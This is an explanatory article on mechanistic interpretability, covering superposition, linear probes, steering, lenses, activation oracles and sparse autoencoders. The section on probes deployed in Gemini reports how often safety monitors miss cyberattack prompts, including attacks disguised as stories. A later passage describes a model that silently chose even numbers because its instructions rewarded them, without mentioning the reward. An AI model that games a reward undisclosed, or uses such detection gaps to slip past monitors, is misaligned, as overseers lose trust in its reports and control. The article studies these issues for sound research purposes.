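# Mechanistic Interpretability: Methods, Open Problems and Research Communities

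## What does mechanistic interpretability try to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in many small steps so that the network gives better outputs on example data. No programmer writes the rules the network follows, so its builders usually know how they trained it but not how it works. Researchers look for the internal parts responsible for a behaviour, describe what each part computes, and test the description by changing those parts and measuring the effect on the output.

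A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Given "The capital of Japan is", any competent model continues with "Tokyo". The training data contained this fact many times, but that doesn't explain how the model produces the answer. A mechanistic explanation must show where in the network "Japan" gets connected with "Tokyo", how the result reaches the end of the sentence, and how the words "capital of" rule out "yen" or "Asia". It should also support predictions, such as that the model will answer "Paris" if an experimenter replaces the internal representation of "Japan" with that of "France" in the right place.

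### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way suited to analyzing its parts. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far.

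The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from one token position to another. For instance, a head can read information from the position of "Japan" and add it to the stream at "is". One set of weights in the head determines which positions it reads from, and a separate set determines what it copies from them.

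An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back to the stream. The entries of the intermediate vector are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The simplest non-linear function in common use is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

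After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. For the prompt about Japan, the logit of "Tokyo" should be highest.

A neural network's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Someone reverse-engineering a program has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables and what the instructions do to them. In Olah's analogy, an interpretability researcher likewise has to work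 out which variables the activations represent and what the weights do to them.

### One answer to the capital question

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) worked out an answer of this kind for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They used 225 prompts, combining 15 countries with 15 phrasings such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". To find the heads that mattered, they replaced a head's output with its average over all the prompts, which removes information about which country the prompt names, and measured how far the score of the right capital fell.

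Two heads stood out, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10 (counting from 0). Both draw mostly on the country's position and carry its name to the end of the sentence. When Lv and colleagues applied the final matrix to the residual stream partway through the network, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Late MLP layers add a component that pushes the stream towards the capital. Lv and colleagues liken this to a function, get_capital(X), with the heads supplying X.

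This account is probably too simple. The head in layer 9 maps some countries to their capitals through its weights, so even in this small model the heads do part of the recall. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a different division of work, in which early MLP layers build up information at the country's position and later heads extract the capital from there. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes four separate mechanisms. Each raises the scores of both right and wrong answers, but their sum does better than any one alone.

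Factual recall is the field's favourite example, and it looks no simpler in newer models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed the representation of her name through only a few chosen layers, and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. Most facts needed several layers, often non-adjacent ones, and most could also be retrieved through a second set of layers. They conclude that knowledge retrieval is "far from being well understood".

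Studying a model's internals can reveal things that its output alone doesn't show. *MicroLens* (2026) looked at how the model Gemma-3-4B-it answers two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 92% of 25 American examples, the state became readable in the activations before the capital did, and swapping in another state's representation at the city's position could make the model name that other state's capital. So the model seems to identify Texas first and use it to find Austin. With 51 world cities and their countries, this order mostly disappeared. In 77% of cases, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier, as one would expect if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. The model apparently uses different mechanisms for two questions of the same form, even when it can answer both correctly.

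### Features and circuits

Researchers call what a head carries from "Japan" to "is" a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed features as the basic unit for understanding networks. Their example was a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. When they optimised images to excite one of these neurons, the images showed curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited the neuron, it gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and largely reproduced the original's behaviour.

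Features are hard to define precisely. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then so does an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes any that a network has learned but people don't yet understand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

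The working assumption about how networks store features is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that activations break down into separately understandable features, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and strength x₁, and so on for the others, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, and a later layer can pick out any one feature with a single weighted sum. The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares each direction to a slider that heads and MLP layers adjust as a token passes through. The hypothesis concerns only the step from features to activations, so the network can still use non-linear computation to detect features in raw text. Some researchers doubt that all features are single directions.

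A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that strong weights connect a car detector to features in the previous layer that detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. For a language model, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an idealised case in which one large weight in an MLP layer connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature, and that weight is the stored fact. Circuits are attractive as explanations because claims about them can be tested and shown to be wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights are edited.

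### Superposition

All this would be fairly easy if every neuron stood for one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret, because a weight between two neurons with five meanings each could matter for any of 25 pairs of meanings.

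Olah and colleagues also noticed a source of this mixing. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars fairly cleanly, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition. More generally, superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not quite orthogonal (at right angles).

The smallest useful example has three features in a two-dimensional space. Give each feature a unit vector, 120 degrees from the other two:

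W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5. Adding up the vectors of the active features stores them in a single vector. Taking the dot product of that vector with a feature's direction, then applying a ReLU, reads the feature back out.

| Active features | Readout | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
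| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All of them | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, it is recovered perfectly because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, both are recovered at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and the information is lost.

How well this storage scheme works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 5% of the inputs with at least one active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%, and the scheme is close to useless. Features that are rarely active are called sparse. Many properties of text are plausibly sparse. For example, a feature that represents Japan would be inactive on most tokens.

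*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. The network in the experiments compresses a list of artificial features x into a smaller vector Wx, then tries to reconstruct x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is an adjustable offset. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

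The reason lies in the error that training minimises. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the error has roughly two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum penalises features that the network fails to represent, and the second penalises interference between those it does represent. For the three vectors above, with equal importance of 1, the first sum is 0 and the second is six terms of 0.25, or 1.5 in total. Dropping one feature and placing the other two at right angles reduces the total to 1, so training a linear network does not favour the triangle. With a ReLU and one active feature at a time, each interference term becomes Iⱼ·ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². With b at zero, negative dot products then add nothing to the error, so the triangle's error falls to 0. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have positive dot products,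 and a negative offset b can cancel small overlaps like these.

The effect is larger in spaces with more than two dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions could in principle represent far more features than it has dimensions. However, Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy model.

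In an MLP layer, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. By contrast, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate them all, adjust the weights on either side to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore have to find the meaningful directions in the residual stream some other way.

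### How the approach differs from its neighbours

Many popular tools for explaining neural networks assign scores to inputs. A saliency map colours the pixels of an image by how strongly they influence the classification, and SHAP gives each part of the input a numerical share of the output. Applied to the Tokyo prompt, such a method might give "Japan" and "capital" the highest scores. These scores are useful, but they don't show what the network did with those words. The American and world-city questions in *MicroLens* could well receive similar scores, although the model seems to answer them in different ways. Olah also argues that saliency maps describe a network's behaviour close to one input, and there are far too many possible inputs to examine individually, whereas the weights are a finite description that covers all of them. He doesn't expect reading that description to be easier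 than reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

Other methods start from a concept that a person has chosen. For example, a researcher might choose "country", collect texts that mention a country and texts that don't, and look for activations that distinguish them. This works well when the concept is the right one, but it can only find what someone thought to look for. *Zoom In* describes neurons that nobody had predicted, which respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth areas on the other. This pattern is apparently a cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. Concept-based methods are not strictly separate from mechanistic interpretability, though. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) point out in *Unboxing the Black Box* that training classifiers on activations is older than the field, and that researchers now often count it as one of the field's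 methods.

### Origin of the name

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to the "Circuits" thread, a series of articles on vision models that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which were then the dominant approach to interpreting vision models and had begun to attract serious criticism. Researchers have since applied the term to much other work, and research communities disagree about which work it should cover.

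Several members of the group moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned from images to language. Their 2021 paper on transformers gave the first explicit definition of the field, as an attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of transformers, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They studied models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 of each. In the two-layer models they found what they named induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, so that "ABABA" leads to "B". Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and they described this as a major weakness of the work.

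## What can be read from a model's activations?

The simplest way to find out whether a network represents a property is to try to predict that property from the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to make this prediction. Training the probe does not change the network.

### Training a linear probe

To probe for the concept "country", a researcher labels a few thousand texts 1 (about a country) or 0 (about something else), runs the model on all of them and stores one activation vector h per text, for example the residual stream at the last token of a middle layer. The probe then computes

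p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is an offset. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a text with w·h + b = 2.2 gets a probability of 0.90. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The researcher then counts the errors on texts not used in training.

Another method needs less compute because it skips the training. It subtracts the average activation of the texts labelled 0 from the average of those labelled 1, which gives the difference-of-means direction, v.

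The two directions can differ. For example, suppose activations have only two entries, the property adds (1, 1), and something unrelated adds a large random amount to the second entry. With enough texts, the difference of means is (1, 1), but training the probe gives (1, 0), because the first entry alone separates the texts perfectly and the second is noisy. So w best separates the two groups, while v is the average change in activations when the property is present. For detection alone, w is usually better, but someone who wants to change the model's behaviour has more reason to choose v.

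### What accuracy leaves open

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. The activation at the word "cat" almost certainly contains enough information to identify the word, so a powerful probe could memorise which words are nouns and label parts of speech correctly even if the network never computed them.

*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises earlier work on how a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. Probe accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence about the network.

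*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure the problem. If the real task is to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it for every occurrence, so "cat" might have tag 17 in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

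As a hypothetical example, a probe that scores 0.95 on the real labels and 0.90 on the random ones has a selectivity of 0.05. Because it can memorise most of the random labels, its 0.95 on the real ones is weak evidence. A probe that scores 0.94 and 0.60 has a selectivity of 0.34 and is far more informative, despite its slightly lower accuracy on the real labels.

Hewitt and Liang found much the same pattern in ELMo, a 2018 language model that isn't a transformer. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%)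 but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Word identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights, so it does not depend only on the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity therefore reflects both the probe and the representation, which makes comparing it across networks risky.

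The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from activations along a model's written reasoning, and a probe could do well by detecting how far along the reasoning was. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

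A failed probe proves even less than a successful one, because it shows only that this kind of probe couldn't extract the property at that layer and position.

### Steering

Even a very selective probe shows only that information is present. The network might never use it. To test that, an experimenter can change the activation along the direction v while the model is running and see whether the output changes as predicted:

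h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. If v has length 1, the reading v·h rises by exactly α, and any later component that reads this direction receives a stronger signal. A negative α pushes the other way, and subtracting (v·h)v removes h's component along v. If v represents "about a country", a positive α should make the model continue a neutral text as though it were about a country. The experimenter has to check that a random vector of the same length does not have this effect, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs the output.

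A successful push shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it, since the push may create an activation that no real text produces. Removing the direction, which seems to be the natural test of reliance, can also mislead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". The same information may survive in other directions, where a newly trained probe could still find it.

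Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers read a model's activations and then changed them. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or shown the board. Non-linear probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit that board.

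In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that the earlier linear probes had failed because of the choice of labels. The earlier work had labelled squares as black, white or empty, but the model represents them relative to the player whose turn it is, as "mine", "yours" or empty. Linear probes worked well with these labels, and adding the directions they found to the residual stream changed the predicted moves. However, Othello-GPT is a small model of a board game, and the right answer for every square is known, which is rarely the case for what researchers want to read from a language model.

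### Probes in a deployed model

Probes are attractive for monitoring because they take little extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to use probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts labelled the short attack prompts, as well as harmless prompts that look similar, such as a request to explain how a past data breach happened.

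The simplest probe scores every token with w·h and takes the average. It missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because averaging dilutes the attack's high scores when most of the prompt is harmless. For example, if an attack has 50 tokens that each score +10 and every other token scores −1, the average in a 200-token prompt is 1.75, and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, roughly the size of the long test prompts, the average is about −1, and the probe raises no alarm.

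One remedy is to use the highest score instead of the average, but this can cause too many false alarms. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and takes the highest average.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
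|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, short training data | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added to training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe, short training data | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

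An attention probe weights every token in the prompt according to that token's activations. Training one on long prompts also fixed the problem, but took 22 times as much compute. None of the design changes made probes reliably detect attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised by rewriting them as part of a story. The selected probe still missed more than 40% of these attacks.

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model classifies the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination had a lower measured error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Google has used the findings in probes that monitor user-facing versions of Gemini. The findings are evidence that a probe can be useful, but also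 that its accuracy on familiar data poorly predicts its accuracy on new kinds of input.

### From the logit lens to the J-space

Probes are often alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which look for features without labels. Other methods turn activations into words, so they also don't require the researcher to choose a property first.

The logit lens, the oldest of these methods in common use, requires no training. It applies the model's final matrix, W, to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as Lv and colleagues did with their questions about capitals. It assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer, which is roughly true near the end of a network but much less so near the beginning. A variant, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer, trained to make the prediction from that layer match the model's final output.

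Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute the correction from the network itself. They ask how much each entry of the final residual stream moves when an entry at layer ℓ moves slightly. The table of these slopes is called a Jacobian. They average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, and the readout becomes

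lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. If J leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. The averaging is there to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular sentence. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer, whereas their Jacobian lens more often shows the steps before it.

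When Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. A suggestive word near the top of a ranked list isn't much evidence by itself, since a reader can overlook the words that make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped the parts of the activation that lie along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

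Swapping the two animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the two answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to represent the animal first and use it to work out the number. If the animal swap had changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction contained a little of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Each vocabulary token has its own lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that one can build by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, but it appears to carry much of the reasoning. To test this, they computed a vector for the unspoken step in each of 90 questions, using a difference of means instead of the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the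 part inside the J-space produced the predicted answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder, which held most of the variation. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

Information that can be read from a model's activations may affect some tasks and have no visible effect on others, which matters to anyone working with probes. In one experiment with a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed the model's answers to the first two tasks, for example from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed the foreign sentence. This pattern held across eight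 passages, a small sample, but the effect was nearly all or nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes a small amount of information available to many brain processes at once. Some of the resemblance follows from their method. They chose the directions for their effect on the model's words, so it is unsurprising that these directions affect what the model reports. The results on silent reasoning are harder to explain by the method.

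Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), one of several commentaries that Anthropic invited. They say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that the paper changed partly in response. Their commentary is closer to peer review than to a replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a reproduction of a small example on an open model, and concludes that the work neither shows nor rules out subjective experience in Claude.

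The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, although extensions cover some longer phrases. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation in full sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to accept activation vectors alongside ordinary text. They add the vector v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, using the steering formula with the strength set so that the addition is as long as h itself:

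h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicted the words that came before or after the activations.

One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But the oracle may be relying on text inversion, in which it reconstructs the text around the activation and answers from that, as any reader of the text could.

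To test whether oracles can read information that isn't in the prompt, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave the oracles activations from prompts containing only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked for facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Since the prompts didn't contain the answers, the oracles must have got some information from the activations beyond the prompt's text, though not reliably.

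Oracles are not trained to express uncertainty, and they often give confident wrong answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suggest asking the same question repeatedly. In a version of the secret-word test, 46.6% of single answers were right. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right. Checking for agreement can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time. They also trained oracles further on specific tasks, but these consistently did no better than a simple linear probe. Oracles look most useful for open questions, where there is no obvious label to train a probe on.

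### Natural language autoencoders

A question can itself suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian may say yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. They train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from the text alone, and training reduces the error

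‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A text that leaves out what the activation contains should make reconstruction harder. Both copies first practise on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. After the practice stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variation in activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

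Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a true explanation, because the two copies could develop a private code that hides the real information in word choice or order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of a code.

A bigger problem is that explanations can include invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Researchers can easily catch such false claims by checking the passage, but the claims were common, and further training didn't make them rarer. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often right than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim also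 tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

Claims about what the model is planning or assuming are harder to check, since no passage contains the answer, but the reconstructor allows a causal test of them. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ends in "rabbit", and the explanation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, along with the related rhymes, then reconstructed activations from both versions and used the difference as a steering vector. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes in clumsy sentences.

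A second experiment is more convincing because the edit didn't name the desired output. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently doesn't occur through Anthropic's public interface.

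These tests support particular explanations, but they don't guarantee that the next one will be correct. Anthropic's researchers have used the method to generate leads in safety audits, which they then followed up by other means. The verbaliser is itself a large language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things that the activation does not contain. They expect linear probes and sparse autoencoders to be less prone to this, because both apply much simpler operations to the activation.

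## How well do sparse autoencoders find features?

Probes find only what a researcher has thought to look for, and someone checking a model for unwanted behaviors can't list them all in advance. Examining neurons one by one doesn't solve this, because many are polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope the dictionary's entries correspond to the features that the model stores in superposition.

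### Training the dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, z:

z = f(W_e h + b_e)

The decoder uses z to build a copy of the activation, here written h':

h' = W_d z + b_d

W_e and W_d are matrices of weights, b_e and b_d are offsets, and f is a non-linear function, originally the ReLU. Researchers call each entry of z a latent. Each latent has one row of W_e, which determines what activates it, and one column of W_d, which is the direction it adds to the copy.

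In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, a good dictionary would have the three feature directions as the columns of W_d, and the encoder would take the dot product of h with each of them. Whenever a single feature was active, the SAE would identify it and rebuild h exactly. In a real model nobody knows the directions, so training has to find them from the activations alone. It does this by reducing

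‖h − h'‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the latents' sizes, where λ sets how strongly training favours sparsity. Without this penalty, an SAE could copy activations perfectly without finding any features, by using two latents for each coordinate of h, one for positive values and one for negative values.

The penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate the strength of features. Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 and is present with strength x, and the SAE assigns it strength z. Its share of the loss is (x − z)² + λz, which is smallest when z = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out at 0.9.

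Two popular variants avoid this. TopK drops the penalty, keeps the K largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Its penalty depends on the number of active latents, not their size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) introduced BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes only the average number of active latents per token, so some tokens can have more than others.

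Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Each had 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of residual stream dimensions, with an average of 80 to 320 active at a time. Training one SAE on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

### From latent to label

Training an SAE produces directions without names. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shows what naming a latent involves by studying one closely. It belongs to an SAE with about 131,000 latents in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 models.

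To name a latent, researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and ask a language model what they have in common. For one latent, the answer was "mentions of living rooms".

Such a label is a guess until someone tests it. The usual test is to give a language model the label and some new passages, and have it predict which passages activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't, so random guessing scores about 0.5. This test can only reveal mistakes that the chosen passages cover.

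Kantamneni and colleagues found an easily missed mistake in the interpretation of the living-room latent, which seems to detect an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. The latent separated English sentences containing the phrase from those without it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking), but the AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. When they tried translations of the phrase in 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

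Some labels are wrong. One latent picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

The last step is to intervene. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the standard procedure, called clamping. The experimenter sets one latent to a chosen value α, decodes the edited list, and adds back the reconstruction error h − h' so that nothing else changes. Because the decoder is linear, most of this cancels out, and the edited activation is

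h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

where zᵢ is the latent's original value and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Clamping is therefore the steering formula with a vector from the SAE. If clamping the living-room latent to a high value made the model bring up living rooms in unrelated answers, that would be causal evidence for the label.

### Early results and open collections

Anthropic demonstrated the approach in 2023 on a one-layer language model, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues wrote a similar early paper. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as typical labels from this early work. In 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its activation made the chatbot mention the bridge in its answers whatever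 the question. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 the same year.

Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive, so most later research has used public collections. Most of the comparisons below use SAEs from Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, which covers Llama 3.1 8B. The website Neuronpedia shows automatically generated labels for many of their latents.

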